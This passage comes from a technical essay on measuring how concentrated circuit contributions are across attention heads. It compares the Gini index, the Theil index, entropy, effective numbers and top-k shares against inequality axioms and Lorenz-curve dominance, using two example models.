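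Venkatesh ablates the top heads. The study uses the Mary-and-John task and another in which the model continues a repeated sequence of random tokens. Removing 80 percent of the ability to continue the sequence required ablating 22 and 28 heads in the two Pythia models that had it, and between two and six in the Qwen2.5 models.

In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) keep the top heads, ablate the rest, and count how many heads account for 90 percent of the model's preference for the right answer. They compared GPT-2 with a version trained further with a penalty on attention links between words, which left only 0.22 percent of the links active and the prediction error almost unchanged. On a prompt that requires copying a string of letters, the original model needed 61 of its 144 heads and the sparse one needed 9. They tried ablating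 heads by replacing their outputs with zero and with an average, and reported whichever gave the smaller circuit for each model. A count suits their aim of finding circuits small enough for people to understand.

They also added up attribution scores until they reached 90 percent of one feature's effect on another. This took 3.4 times fewer heads in the sparse model than in the original, and 16.1 times fewer key–query pairs (the links between particular words within a head), so the choice of unit mattered here too.

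### The count above a threshold

The simplest measure is the number of units whose contribution exceeds a cutoff. With a cutoff of zero, A has 100 contributing heads and B has 20. With a cutoff of 0.5 percent of the total, which Arora and colleagues used in one experiment, A has 1 and B still has 20. With a cutoff of 0.4 percent, A has 100 again, because each of its 99 small heads contributes 0.404 percent. With a cutoff of 10 percent, A has 1 and B has none.

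Hurley and Rickard consider a cutoff of zero completely inappropriate for noisy data, because a tiny value then counts as much as a large one. With any other cutoff, the count depends on the value chosen. If the cutoff is a fixed amount, such as 0.1 points of logit difference, rather than a fraction of the total, the count also rises whenever all contributions grow by the same factor. None of the other measures in this section has that problem.

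### The results side by side

| Measure | Model A | Model B | More concentrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gini index | 0.59 | 0.80 | B |
| Shannon entropy (lower is more concentrated) | 2.51 | 3.00 | A |
| Theil index | 2.09 | 1.61 | A |
| Effective number, from entropy | 12.3 | 20 | A |
| Effective number, from squared shares | 2.8 | 20 | A |
| Hoyer index | 0.93 | 0.61 | A |
| Top-1 share | 60% | 5% | A |
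| Top-20 share | 68% | 100% | B |
| Number to 60% | 1 | 12 | A |
| Number to 80% | 51 | 16 | B |
| Heads above 0.5% of the total | 1 | 20 | A |
| Heads above zero | 100 | 20 | B |

The measures disagree about which model is more concentrated because the two models' Lorenz curves cross. Counting the rows that favor each model would not resolve the disagreement, since several rows repeat the same information. When the number of heads is fixed, entropy, the Theil index and the first effective number are three forms of one measure, and the second effective number and the Hoyer index are two forms of another.

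### How researchers justify their choice

Buratti and colleagues developed GradSkip, a method for finding which parts of an image a vision transformer relied on. It gives more weight to attention heads that focus on a few places, and it measures focus with the Gini index of each head's attention values. Buratti and colleagues preferred the Gini index to Shannon entropy because the Gini index always lies between 0 and 1, so they could combine it directly with a second weight based on gradients.

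This is a weak reason to prefer the Gini index. Dividing the Theil index by ln n also gives a value between 0 and 1, and GradSkip then divides each head's index by the sum over all heads in the layer, which would put any non-negative measure on the same scale. The choice of index can still change which head gets more weight. Suppose a layer had two heads, one with attention values distributed like the contributions in A and the other like those in B. The Gini index would give the first head a focus weight of 42 percent and the second 58 percent. The Theil index would give them 57 and 43 percent.

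In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) used their own data to compare candidate measures for identifying features that promote one clear group of words. For each feature, they listed its estimated effect on every word or word piece in the model's vocabulary. They checked how closely 23 measures, including the Gini index and the top-k share, correlated with one another, and kept three that were only moderately correlated. One is the entropy over the 100 highest-scoring words. The other two measure how similar the top ten words are, one in spelling and the other in the model's representation of them.

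This procedure avoids reporting the same information several times, but it does not show which measure of concentration is right. Restricting entropy to the top of the list also changes what it measures. Keeping only the top 20 heads and recalculating their shares lowers the effective number from 12.3 to 2.0 in A but leaves it at 20 in B. Restricted entropy is therefore useful for checking whether one word or head stands out from those ranked closest to it, but it misses a long tail of small effects.

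A third kind of justification appeals to general principles. *A Monosemantic Attribution Framework for Stable Interpretability in Clinical Neuroscience* (2026) applies the Gini index to the absolute values of attribution scores because the index has several properties desirable in a measure of sparseness. Unlike convenience of scale, this reason bears directly on whether the index measures concentration, provided that the particular claim needs those properties.

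## What the inequality axioms require and which measures meet them

Hurley and Rickard checked fifteen measures against their six criteria, and only the Gini index met all of them. However, the Theil index and many other measures also meet all six, so the criteria give much less reason to choose the Gini index than the original result suggests. They are still useful tests of whether a measure tracks concentration, and other researchers have since applied them to pruned neural networks, group fairness and worn machine parts.

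### The six criteria

Hurley and Rickard ignore the order of the units and the signs of the units' contributions. Each criterion defines how a measure must respond to one change in the list of contributions. The table starts from the list [0, 1, 3, 5], which has a Gini index of 0.472 and a Theil index of 0.449.

| Criterion | Nickname | New list | Required result | Gini | Theil |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
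| Transfer principle | Robin Hood | [0, 2, 3, 4] | lower | 0.361 | 0.325 |
| Scale invariance | Scaling | [0, 2, 6, 10] | same | 0.472 | 0.449 |
| Adding a constant | Rising Tide | [1, 2, 4, 6] | lower | 0.327 | 0.182 |
| Cloning invariance | Cloning | [0, 0, 1, 1, 3, 3, 5, 5] | same | 0.472 | 0.449 |
| One unit growing without limit | Bill Gates | [0, 1, 3, 14] | higher | 0.611 | 0.732 |
| Padding | Babies | [0, 0, 1, 3, 5] | higher | 0.578 | 0.673 |

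The first four axioms are Dalton's, except that he thought multiplying every income by the same factor should reduce inequality, whereas the modern rule, scale invariance, is that it should make no difference. For circuits, this means that a model does not count as more concentrated just because its effects are larger overall. Venkatesh's figure for the top head fails this criterion because it is an absolute drop in logit difference.

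The growth criterion requires concentration to rise only when the growing unit is already one of the largest. Growth in a smaller unit can make the list more equal. For example, if the 1 in [0, 1, 3, 5] grows to 3, the Gini index falls to 0.341.

Hurley and Rickard's example of cloning is faulty. It compares [0, 1, 3, 5] with [0, 0, 1, 1, 3, 5], which duplicates only the two smaller values. Even the Gini index changes between those lists, from 0.472 to 0.567. A true clone duplicates all four values, giving eight, as in the table. Hurley and Rickard also call cloning invariance an "arguable criterion" for some applications. Cloning invariance matters only when the lists being compared differ in length.

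### Three criteria imply the other three

Hurley and Rickard prove that any measure that obeys the transfer principle and scale invariance also meets the growth criterion. For example, moving half of every smaller contribution in [0, 1, 3, 5] to the largest unit gives [0, 0.5, 1.5, 7]. Each move is a transfer in reverse, so concentration rises. Doubling every value then gives [0, 1, 3, 14], and scale invariance means this step leaves concentration unchanged. The smaller units are back at their original values, and only the largest has grown. Moving a different fraction produces a different amount of growth.

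If the measure also obeys cloning invariance, it must meet the padding criterion. Their proof works for a list of any length, but two units are enough to show the steps:

1. Make three copies of [1, 3], which leaves concentration unchanged: [1, 3, 1, 3, 1, 3].
2. Empty the last copy, giving 0.5 to each remaining 1 and 1.5 to each remaining 3. These are transfers in reverse, so concentration rises: [1.5, 4.5, 1.5, 4.5, 0, 0].
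3. Multiply everything by 2/3, which changes nothing: [1, 3, 1, 3, 0, 0].
4. This list is two copies of [1, 3, 0], so [1, 3, 0] must be more concentrated than [1, 3].

A third link is missing from their paper. The transfer principle and scale invariance also imply the Rising Tide criterion. Suppose the n contributions add up to T and we add a constant a to each. Every unit's new share is then a mixture of its old share and an equal share:

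new share = (1 − w) × old share + w × (1/n), where w = na / (T + na)

Adding the same positive amount to every value moves each share the same fraction of the way towards 1/n. Units above the average lose share, units below it gain the same total, and none crosses the average. The change is therefore a series of transfers from larger units to smaller ones, so concentration must fall. For example, adding 0.5 to each value in [1, 3, 5] gives [1.5, 3.5, 5.5]. The largest share falls from 55.6 to 52.4 percent, the smallest rises from 11.1 to 14.3 percent, and the middle one stays at 33.3 percent.

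Pastor, Mora-Jiménez and colleagues (2015), in *Mathematics of Sparsity and Entropy*, derive the same link from a broader claim, that a mixture of two lists is always less concentrated than the more concentrated of the two. The argument above needs only the case in which all the entries in one list are equal. In a related result from economics, Lando, Arab and Oliveira (2021), in *Transform orders and stochastic monotonicity of statistical functionals*, note that any index that respects the ordering of Lorenz curves is scale invariant and never rises when a constant is added to every entry.

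Testing transfers, scaling and cloning is therefore enough to check a new measure, because the other three criteria add no further requirement. For the same reason, it makes little sense to rank measures by how many of the six criteria they meet.

### Errors in the comparison

The comparison is wrong about one of the fifteen measures, ℓ2/ℓ1, which is the square root of the sum of squares, divided by the sum. Hurley and Rickard find that it obeys transfers and scaling but fails Rising Tide, a combination that the third link rules out. Adding 0.5 to each value in [1, 3, 5] lowers the measure from 0.657 to 0.637, as Rising Tide requires.

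Their derivation is correct up to its last line. If S is the sum of the n contributions and a is the constant added to each, the condition for the measure to fall should simplify to a > −2S/n, which every positive a satisfies. Their table is also inconsistent. It lists the Hoyer index as satisfying Rising Tide and ℓ2/ℓ1 as failing it, but for a fixed number of units the Hoyer index is just a rescaled version of ℓ2/ℓ1.

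Their entry for Shannon entropy also has a problem, but a different one, which is its sign. They require every measure to rise with sparsity and reversed the sign of several measures to achieve this, but they left entropy in its usual form, which rises as the contributions become more equal. It then failed all six criteria. The effect is visible in one of their own experiments, where they generated lists of zeros and ones with a growing proportion of zeros, and every measure except entropy rose in some way. The failure on scaling is a separate mistake, because [0, 1, 3, 5] and [0, 2, 6, 10] have the same shares and therefore the same entropy.

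Negative entropy, computed from ordinary shares instead of squared ones, meets four of the six criteria. It fails cloning because duplicating the list adds ln 2 to the entropy, and it fails padding because adding idle units does not change it. Subtracting the entropy from ln n corrects both failures and gives the Theil index.

### Why many measures pass

The Theil index was not among the fifteen measures. It is the average of z ln z over all units, where z is a unit's contribution divided by the mean contribution. Scaling the list does not change any z, and cloning does not change an average. The function z ln z curves upwards, so moving two values closer together without changing their total lowers the average, as the transfer principle requires. The other three criteria follow from these three.

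The same argument works for the average of any function that curves upwards, so infinitely many measures meet all six criteria. The function z², for example, gives n divided by the participation ratio. The participation ratio as a fraction of n therefore also meets the criteria, if we read a lower fraction as more concentrated.

Hurley and Rickard included a version of this measure in the 2009 journal edition of their paper, which names two measures that meet all six criteria. The second, the pq-mean, compares two kinds of average of the contributions. With p = 1 and q = 2, it equals −√(participation ratio / n). *Pruning Deep Neural Networks from a Sparsity Perspective* (2023) proves that its PQ Index also meets the six criteria, but that index is just the pq-mean plus 1.

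Cao, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Research on Sparsity Measures for Rotating Machinery Health Monitoring*, tested the Theil formula under the name "negative entropy". Their table shows it failing the growth criterion, but their text lists that criterion among those it meets. They calculate how the measure changes as one of two units grows and observe that the change can be negative. By their formula, the change is negative only while the growing unit is the smaller of the two and positive once it is the larger, so the Theil index passes.

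Cao and colleagues also find that a "smoothness index", the geometric mean of a list divided by its arithmetic mean, fails four criteria. Like entropy, the index rises as a list becomes more equal. They multiplied it by −1 when they plotted it against bearing wear, but not when they tested it against the criteria. Subtracting the index from 1 gives one of Atkinson's inequality measures, which obey transfers, scaling and cloning according to *A Unified Approach to Measuring Poverty and Inequality*. However, this particular Atkinson measure is of little use for circuits, because if even one unit contributes nothing, the geometric mean is zero and the measure is 1, whatever the other units contribute.

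Maronidis, Chatzilari and colleagues (2016), in *A Generalised Differential Framework for Measuring Signal Sparsity*, prove that a family of generalizations of the Gini index also meets the criteria, with the Gini index as its simplest member. They found that the best member for reconstructing a compressed signal depended on the type of data, how sparse the signal was and how far it had been compressed.

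Han, Wang and Wu (2025) study another family in *Higher-order Gini indices*. The index of order m uses the gap between the largest and smallest contributions among m units drawn at random with replacement. It equals the average gap divided by m times the mean contribution. The ordinary Gini index has m = 2, and higher orders are more sensitive to the extremes.

They apply the family to household wealth. Since 2010, China, Canada and the United Kingdom have had similar Gini indices, although the richest 1 percent and 10 percent hold larger shares in China. The index of order 10 is higher in China than in the other two. They use higher orders to find differences that the ordinary Gini index misses, but do not consider them better in general.

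The order also changes the ranking of model A, which has one dominant head, and model B, which has twenty equal ones. B has the higher ordinary Gini index, but at order 10 A's index is higher, at 0.57 compared with 0.45 for B. Both indices meet all six criteria, as does the Theil index, which also ranks A higher. The two models' Lorenz curves cross, so the criteria don't determine which model is more concentrated.

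The criteria rule out some measures in common use. *Toward Unifying Group Fairness Evaluation from a Sparsity Perspective* (2025) applies them to the maximum pairwise difference, the gap between the largest and smallest values. This measure meets only the cloning and growth criteria. It stays the same after any transfer between middle-ranking units, and it doubles when every value doubles.

### Fixing the maximum at 1

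Hurley and Rickard say it would be useful for a measure to equal 1 in the most concentrated case. No measure can do this for lists of every length and also satisfy the transfer, scaling and cloning axioms. Suppose a measure gives 1 to both [0, 1] and [0, 0, 0, 2], because one unit contributes everything in each. Cloning [0, 1] gives [0, 0, 1, 1], so that list must also score 1. But a transfer turns [0, 0, 0, 2] into [0, 0, 1, 1], so the same list must score less than 1.

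The Gini index avoids the contradiction because its maximum, 1 − 1/n, depends on the length of the list. Some authors divide the index by this maximum so that it can reach 1. The corrected index is 0.630 for [0, 1, 3, 5] but drops to 0.540 if we duplicate the list. Pastor and colleagues report that the Gini index fails cloning because they use a different formula, the usual index times n/(n + 1), which gives 0.378 for the same list and 0.420 for its clone.

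The Hoyer index has a maximum of 1 whatever the list's length, so it fails cloning too. For model A, it falls from 0.93 to 0.90 when we duplicate the list. Hurley and Rickard note that the failure becomes small for long lists and doesn't matter when comparing lists of the same length. In an experiment with random lists of growing length, the Hoyer and Gini indices both approached stable values.

### Squaring and other transformations

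Squaring the contributions before calculating their shares breaks the transfer principle. Moving 1 from the middle unit to the smallest in the list [1, 3, 10] gives [2, 2, 10], which should lower concentration. But the squared values change from [1, 9, 100] to [4, 4, 100], and the sum of their squared shares rises from 0.833 to 0.860. This happens because making the two smaller units more equal reduces the sum of their squares, which raises the largest unit's share of the squared total from 90.9 to 92.6 percent.

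Switching to the Gini index does not solve the problem. Changing the list from [0, 3, 10] to [1, 2, 10] makes the contributions more equal, yet the Gini index of their squares rises from 0.612 to 0.629. The index obeys the transfer principle for any list it is computed on, but a transfer between contributions is not a transfer between their squares.

It is safe to square the shares after calculating them, as the participation ratio and the Hoyer index do. The shares always add up to 1, so making two of them more equal always lowers the sum of their squares. For [1, 3, 10] and [2, 2, 10], that sum falls from 0.561 to 0.551.

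Whether squaring first is a mistake depends on what counts as the contribution. Engineers often care about a signal's energy, which is the square of its size, and can reasonably apply the transfer principle to energy. Jin and colleagues had only the values in a hidden state, not an estimate of each unit's effect on the output, so they could reasonably square the values or not. But if contributions are drops in logit difference, their squares have no such meaning, and an author should calculate shares from the drops themselves.

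The softmax function causes more failures. It turns scores into positive numbers that add up to 1 by raising e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and dividing each result by the total. Liu and Deng apply it to a feature's effects on words before they calculate entropy. For scores of 0, 1 and 3, the effective number of words is 1.69. Doubling the scores lowers it to 1.11, so the measure is not scale invariant. Adding 10 to each score has no effect, so the measure also fails Rising Tide.

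The second failure is reasonable for scores that measure effects on words. A language model also uses softmax to turn its word scores into probabilities, so adding a constant to every score would not change its predictions. But softmax would still give a positive share to an attention head with no effect, because e raised to the power 0 is 1.

### Measures that use only part of the list

The top-k share obeys the transfer principle only weakly, meaning that a transfer never raises it but may leave it unchanged. Moving contribution from one of the top k units to a unit outside the top k lowers it. A transfer within either group has no effect. For example, the largest unit holds 71 percent of the total in both [1, 3, 10] and [2, 2, 10]. *A Unified Approach to Measuring Poverty and Inequality* reaches the same conclusion about partial mean ratios, which compare average incomes in parts of a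 population, because they too leave out the rest of the distribution.

The number of units needed to reach x percent of the total is also weak in this sense. The number of units above a cutoff is worse, because it can fall when the computation becomes less concentrated. For example, if three units have shares of 5, 12 and 83 percent, two of them exceed a cutoff of 10 percent. If the two smaller shares even out to 8.5 percent each, only one unit exceeds the cutoff, so the computation looks more concentrated.

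The next table applies the six criteria to the measures from the previous section. We orient each measure so that higher values mean more concentration, and ignore lists in which one unit contributes everything. "Weakly" means the measure never moves the wrong way but sometimes stays the same when it should change. A measure that always stays the same when it should change fails. "Nearly" means the measure passes except for rounding.

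| Measure | Transfers | Scaling | Constant | Cloning | Growth | Padding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gini index | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Theil index | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Either effective number, divided by n | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Entropy, or either effective number | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | no |
| Hoyer index | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
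| Gini or Theil index, divided by its maximum | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Top-k share, fixed k | weakly | yes | yes | no | weakly | no |
| Top share, fixed percentage of units | weakly | yes | yes | nearly | weakly | weakly |
| Number to x% | weakly | yes | weakly | no | weakly | no |
| Number to x%, divided by n | weakly | yes | weakly | nearly | weakly | yes |
| Number of units above zero | weakly | yes | weakly | no | no | no |
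| Number of units above a fixed share of the total | no | yes | no | no | weakly | no |
| Gini or Theil index of squared contributions | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Entropy after softmax | no | no | no | no | yes | no |

The Gini and Theil indices of squared contributions meet five of the six criteria but fail the transfer principle, the most basic requirement for a measure of concentration. Entropy meets four, and the two it fails matter only when lists differ in length. Whether failing them is a fault depends on whether the claim is about the share of units or the number of units.

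### Axioms that single out the Gini index

*An elementary characterization of the Gini index* (Plata-Pérez, Sanchez-Perez and Sánchez-Sánchez, 2015) proves that the Gini index is the only function that satisfies a stronger set of four axioms. Two are scale invariance and indifference to the order of the units. The third, standardization, requires the index to be k/n when k of n units contribute nothing and the rest contribute equally. The fourth, comonotone separability, applies to two lists of contributions that have the same total and rank the units in the same order. It requires the index of a weighted average of the lists to equal the same weighted average of their indices.

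These properties determine the value for any list. Take [1, 3, 5], which is a weighted average of three simple lists with the same total:

[1, 3, 5] = 3/9 × [3, 3, 3] + 4/9 × [0, 4.5, 4.5] + 2/9 × [0, 0, 9]

Standardization gives the simple lists indices of 0, 1/3 and 2/3. Separability then requires the index of [1, 3, 5] to be 4/9 × 1/3 + 2/9 × 2/3 = 8/27, or 0.296, which is its Gini index. Every other list can be split into simple lists in the same way, so no other measure can have all four properties.

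The fourth property separates the Gini index from other measures that have the first three. *Gini index and angle measure as special cases of a wider family* (Dniestrzański, 2015) describes a family of measures that have those three. One of them, 1 minus the participation ratio divided by n, equals the Gini index on both [1, 1, 4] and [0, 3, 3], where each measure is 0.333. On the average of those lists, [0.5, 2, 3.5], the Gini index is still 0.333, but the other measure falls to 0.273.

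Claims about circuits seem not to need separability. The lists might come from two inputs, but the property applies only if the heads have the same ranking on both, which will rarely be true of a hundred heads. Standardization is easier to defend because it gives the index a plain meaning when some units are idle and the rest contribute equally. But Dniestrzański points out that standardization makes the index a kind of "poverty counter". The Gini index is always at least the fraction of units that contribute nothing.

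Han and colleagues instead work with the Gini index multiplied by the mean. They require that the measure be an average over random draws of a fixed number of units, that it change smoothly, and that reversing every sign leave it unchanged. If two lists rank the units in the same order, the measure of their sum must also equal the sum of their measures. Only combinations of the higher-order Gini measures satisfy these conditions. If each draw contains two or three units, only the ordinary Gini measure and its multiples remain. With four or more units per draw, other combinations also satisfy the conditions, so the case for the Gini index here depends on a preference for comparing units in pairs.

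*A Proof for Generalized Egalitarianism* (Wei, 2026) gives the most recent characterization, which ranks Lorenz curves directly. It uses two ways of averaging a pair of curves. One averages the cumulative shares at each fraction of the units, and the other averages the fractions of units needed to reach each cumulative share. Averaging two curves with the same third curve, in either way and in the same proportions, must never change which of the two ranks as more equal. The ranking must also be complete and continuous, must place some curves above others, and must never place a curve below another that it lies on or above throughout.

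These conditions allow curves to be ranked only by the area beneath them, which is the Gini ranking. The first kind of averaging is not enough by itself, because it also allows rankings that weight some parts of the curve more than others. Wei's proof replaces an earlier argument by Aaberge, which relied on two theorems to which Wei found counterexamples.

Some economists add the axiom that inequality in a whole population must split exactly into inequality within groups and inequality between them. This leads to a family of measures that includes the Theil index but not the Gini index.

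## When the measures must agree and when they can disagree

Infinitely many measures meet the six criteria, but they all rank some pairs of lists the same way. Every measure that obeys the basic axioms ranks two lists in the same order of concentration if their Lorenz curves do not cross, but some of these measures rank them in opposite orders if the curves cross.

### Lorenz dominance

One list Lorenz-dominates another if its curve is at least as high everywhere and higher somewhere. The dominant list is less concentrated, since its smallest contributors hold a larger share of the total. The curve's height at any point is 1 minus the share held by the units ranked above that point, so comparing the curves of two lists of the same length is equivalent to comparing their top-k shares for every k.

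Measures that ignore the order of the units and obey scale invariance, cloning invariance and the transfer principle must agree whenever one list's curve lies below another's throughout. They all give the list with the lower curve the higher concentration.

The proof turns the more concentrated list into the other one by transfers. Cloning gives the two lists the same length and scaling gives them the same total, and neither changes the measure. Then we find the smallest unit that has more than the unit of the same rank in the target list, and move its contribution to the nearest smaller unit that has too little until one of the two reaches its target. We repeat this step until the lists match.

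The starting list is [0, 1, 3, 6] and the target is [1, 2, 2, 5]. The cumulative shares are 0, 10, 40 and 100 percent in the starting list and 10, 30, 50 and 100 percent in the target, so the starting list has the lower curve. The smallest unit above its target is the 3, and the nearest smaller unit below its target is the 1. Moving 1 from the 3 to the 1 gives [0, 2, 2, 6]. Moving 1 from the 6 to the 0 then gives [1, 2, 2, 5]. The Gini index falls from 0.50 to 0.45 to 0.30, and the Theil index falls from 0.49 to 0.44 to 0.17.

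The procedure always works if the starting curve is the lower one. At the lowest rank where the lists differ, the starting list must have too little, so there is always a smaller unit to receive the excess from a unit with too much. The units between the two already match the target, so the transfer does not reverse the order of any units. Each step brings at least one more unit to its target, so a list of n units needs at most n − 1 steps. Every step is a transfer from a larger unit to a smaller one, so every measure that obeys the transfer principle must fall each time.

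Aaberge, Bourguignon and colleagues (2017), in *Tony Atkinson and His Legacy*, credit the economist Anthony Atkinson with this link between Lorenz curves and transfers, which he published in 1970. Serge-Christophe Kolm had published similar ideas in 1969, but Atkinson learned of them only after a journal had accepted his own paper. The mathematics comes from an older theorem of Hardy, Littlewood and Pólya.

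If the lists have the same length, the proof does not need cloning, so entropy and the Hoyer index must also agree with the other measures. The top-k share and the number to x% satisfy the transfer principle only weakly, so they may rate two lists whose curves do not cross as equal, but they never reverse the ranking.

When the curves do not cross, the theorem guarantees that the indices agree on which distribution is more concentrated, but not on how much more. Cowell (2006), in *Inequality*, compares household incomes in the United States in 1974 and 2004. The share of the poorest fifth fell from 4.3 to 3.4 percent, the share of the richest fifth rose from 44 to 50 percent, and the 2004 curve is lower at every point in the data. All the indices Cowell calculates rose, as the theorem requires. But the Gini index rose by 18 percent, from 0.395 to 0.466, while the Theil index rose by 52 percent,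 from 0.267 to 0.406. A statement such as "50 percent more concentrated" therefore depends on the index even when the curves do not cross.

An index that breaks the transfer principle can rank two distributions in the opposite order from their Lorenz curves. Hippeläinen (2026), in *Measuring inequality and social stratification with Lorenz curvature*, studies a family of indices based on how sharply the Lorenz curve bends. In one example, half of a population earns about three times as much as the other half, and the curve bends sharply where the two halves meet. In a second population, incomes rise smoothly but much more steeply, so its curve is lower throughout and its Gini index is about 0.5, compared with 0.25 for the first. Yet the maximum curvature is about three times as high in the first population. This suits the index's purpose, which is to detect class boundaries, but it means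 the index does not measure concentration. Squaring contributions before calculating shares can accidentally cause the same kind of reversal.

### What crossing curves allow

The curves of models A and B cross. The 87 smallest heads hold 35.2 percent of the total in A and 35.0 percent in B, so B's curve is still slightly lower at that point. From the 88th head on, A's curve is lower. The same switch appeared earlier in the top-k shares, between k = 12 and k = 13.

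The curves would still cross if A's top head held a different share, as long as that share was more than 5 percent and less than 100 percent and the other 99 heads split the rest equally. A's top head would still hold more than any head in B, and A's small heads would each hold something, whereas 80 heads in B hold nothing.

A simple kind of measure shows how a crossing leads to disagreement. It adds up the amounts by which the heads' shares exceed a chosen threshold. With a threshold of 5 percent, A scores 55 points, all from its top head, and B scores 0. With a threshold of 1 percent, the average share, A scores 59 and B scores 80, because twenty of its heads exceed the threshold by 4 points each. At about 2.1 percent, both score 57.9.

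These sums ignore transfers between two heads on the same side of the threshold. Adding a tiny multiple of the sum of squared shares corrects this without changing either of the two opposite rankings. In *Measures of Inequality As an Aggregation of Individual Preferences about Income Distribution*, Le Breton and Trannoy (1987) prove the general result using smoothly curved functions instead of thresholds. For any two lists whose curves cross, one valid measure ranks the first as more concentrated, another ranks the second as more concentrated, and a third ties them. The curves cannot cross when there are only two units, so all valid measures agree, but they can cross with three, as in [1, 1, 4] and [0, 3, 3].

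It is tempting to settle such cases by calculating several measures and going with the majority. But majorities can go round in a circle. Here are three lists of four shares, with their top-k shares in percent:

| List | Top 1 | Top 2 | Top 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| C: 60, 16, 16, 8 | 60 | 76 | 92 |
| D: 50, 30, 10, 10 | 50 | 80 | 90 |
| E: 40, 38, 22, 0 | 40 | 78 | 100 |

C is more concentrated than D by two of the three measures, D is more concentrated than E by two, and E is more concentrated than C by two, so going by the majority of measures doesn't identify a most concentrated list.

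According to the main theorem of Le Breton and Trannoy, which adapts Kenneth Arrow's result about voting, other ways of combining measures fare no better. The theorem concerns rules that turn any set of valid rankings into one complete and consistent ranking. For lists of three or more units, no such rule can meet three conditions at once: the combined ranking agrees with the measures whenever they are unanimous, its ranking of two lists depends only on how the measures rank those two, and no single measure always decides the outcome. Someone therefore has to decide which part of the list matters more when the curves cross.

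### Which part of the list each index weighs

Suppose we move a small share d from the unit at rank i to a smaller unit at rank j, where rank 1 is the smallest, without changing the order. The measures fall by these amounts:

Gini index: 2d × (i − j) / n

Theil index: about d × ln(pᵢ / pⱼ)

Sum of squared shares: about 2d × (pᵢ − pⱼ)

The first two formulas give the exact sizes of the rank and ratio effects noted earlier. The sum of squares, and therefore the participation ratio and the Hoyer index, responds instead to the difference between the shares.

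The next table applies the formulas to three transfers in a list of 100 heads that vary widely in size. Each entry is how much the measure falls, as a multiple of d.

| Transfer | Shares of the two heads | Gini | Theil | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank 100 to rank 99 | 20% and 10% | 0.02 | 0.69 | 0.20 |
| Rank 75 to rank 25 | 0.6% and 0.3% | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.006 |
| Rank 10 to rank 5 | 0.01% and 0.0001% | 0.10 | 4.61 | 0.0002 |

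The columns have different scales, so values can only be compared within a column. The sum of squares depends almost entirely on the largest heads. The Theil index responds equally to the first two transfers, because in both one head is twice as large as the other, and it responds most strongly to the transfer between two tiny heads. The Gini index hardly changes when the two largest heads become more equal, because they are next to each other in rank. It changes fifty times as much when the same amount moves between two modest heads with many others ranked between them.

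Economists often say that the Gini index is most sensitive to the middle of the distribution. Aaberge and colleagues trace this observation to Atkinson's 1970 paper, where it applied to typical income distributions. Inoua (2021), in *Beware the Gini Index! A New Inequality Measure*, rejects the claim that the index is over-sensitive to the middle and derives a sensitivity that depends only on rank. The two positions are compatible. Transferring a given amount between people fifty ranks apart changes the index equally anywhere in the list. But two people whose incomes differ by $1,000 have more people between them where incomes are crowded together, which in most countries is the middle, so a transfer between them changes the index more there.

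In a circuit analysis, most units' contributions are usually near zero. If we compare pairs of units whose contributions differ by the same amount, the Gini index is therefore most sensitive to differences among the many weak units. This is a drawback if the weak contributions are also the least reliable.

### Effective numbers of order q

The effective numbers N(q) make it possible to vary this emphasis gradually, from small units at low q to large ones at high q. (The logarithm of N(q) is the Rényi entropy of order q.) B stays at 20 throughout, while A falls steadily:

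| Order q | 0 | 0.5 | 0.84 | 1 | 2 | Infinite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 100 | 50 | 20.2 | 12.3 | 2.8 | 1.7 |
| Model B | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

At q = 0.5, A's 99 small heads supply 89 percent of the sum used to calculate N(q). At q = 2, A's top head supplies 99.6 percent of it. B is more concentrated than A when q is below about 0.84, and less concentrated when q is above it. Entropy corresponds to q = 1, so A is more concentrated by that measure, but q = 1 is fairly close to the value where the ranking reverses.

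The generalized entropy indices, which Cowell describes, have a similar parameter. A high positive value makes the index very sensitive to transfers at the top, and a negative value makes it sensitive to transfers at the bottom. For lists of the same length and any positive value of the parameter, these indices rank lists exactly as N(q) does with q set to that value. Negative values can't be used if any unit contributes nothing, because the formula then divides by zero.

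If one list Lorenz-dominates another, it has the larger N(q) at every positive, finite q. So when the lines for N(q) cross, as they do for A and B, the Lorenz curves must cross too. But the Lorenz curves can also cross when N(q) at every q and the Gini index all rank the two lists the same way, so checking for dominance requires comparing the curves themselves. An example is the pair of lists with shares [40, 40, 10, 10] and [50, 25, 25, 0], in percent. The second list has the lower N(q) at every q: 3 against 4 at q = 0, 2.83 against 3.30 at q = 1, 2.67 against 2.94 at q = 2, and 2 against 2.5 at infinite q. It also has the higher Gini index, 0.375 against 0.30. Yet the two largest units hold 80 percent of the total in the first list and 75 percent in the second, so the Lorenz curves cross.

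### Two distributions with the same Gini index

An index can also have the same value for two distributions whose curves cross. Inoua compares an exponential distribution with a Pareto distribution whose exponent is 1.5. In the Pareto distribution, the number of units above a given size falls by a factor of 2.8 each time the size doubles. In an exponential distribution, it falls by a constant factor each time the size increases by a fixed amount, so very large units are far rarer. Both have a Gini index of exactly 0.5.

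| | Pareto, exponent 1.5 | Exponential |
|---|---|---|
| Gini index | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Theil index | 0.90 | 0.42 |
| Share of the top 1% | 22% | 6% |
| Share of the top 10% | 46% | 33% |
| Share of the bottom 50% | 21% | 15% |

The largest 1 percent of units hold almost four times as much of the total in the Pareto distribution, but the smaller half of the units also hold more. These two differences cancel in the Gini index. In a network of 100,000 neurons, a Gini index of 0.5 could therefore mean that the largest 1,000 neurons hold 22 percent of the total or 6 percent.

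The Gini index and the top share can rank two distributions in opposite orders. A Pareto distribution with exponent α has a Gini index of 1/(2α − 1), which is 0.33 when α is 2. An exponential distribution has a higher index, 0.5, but its top 1 percent hold about 6 percent of the total, compared with 10 percent for the Pareto distribution.

Inoua concludes that the Gini index underestimates inequality in heavy-tailed distributions, where extreme values are relatively common. He proposes replacing it with the variance divided by the average of the squared values, which equals 1 − (participation ratio / number of units). This measure is 0.5 for the exponential distribution and approaches 1 in very large samples from the Pareto distribution. It is 0.97 for our model A and 0.80 for model B, whereas the Gini index is 0.59 for A and 0.80 for B.

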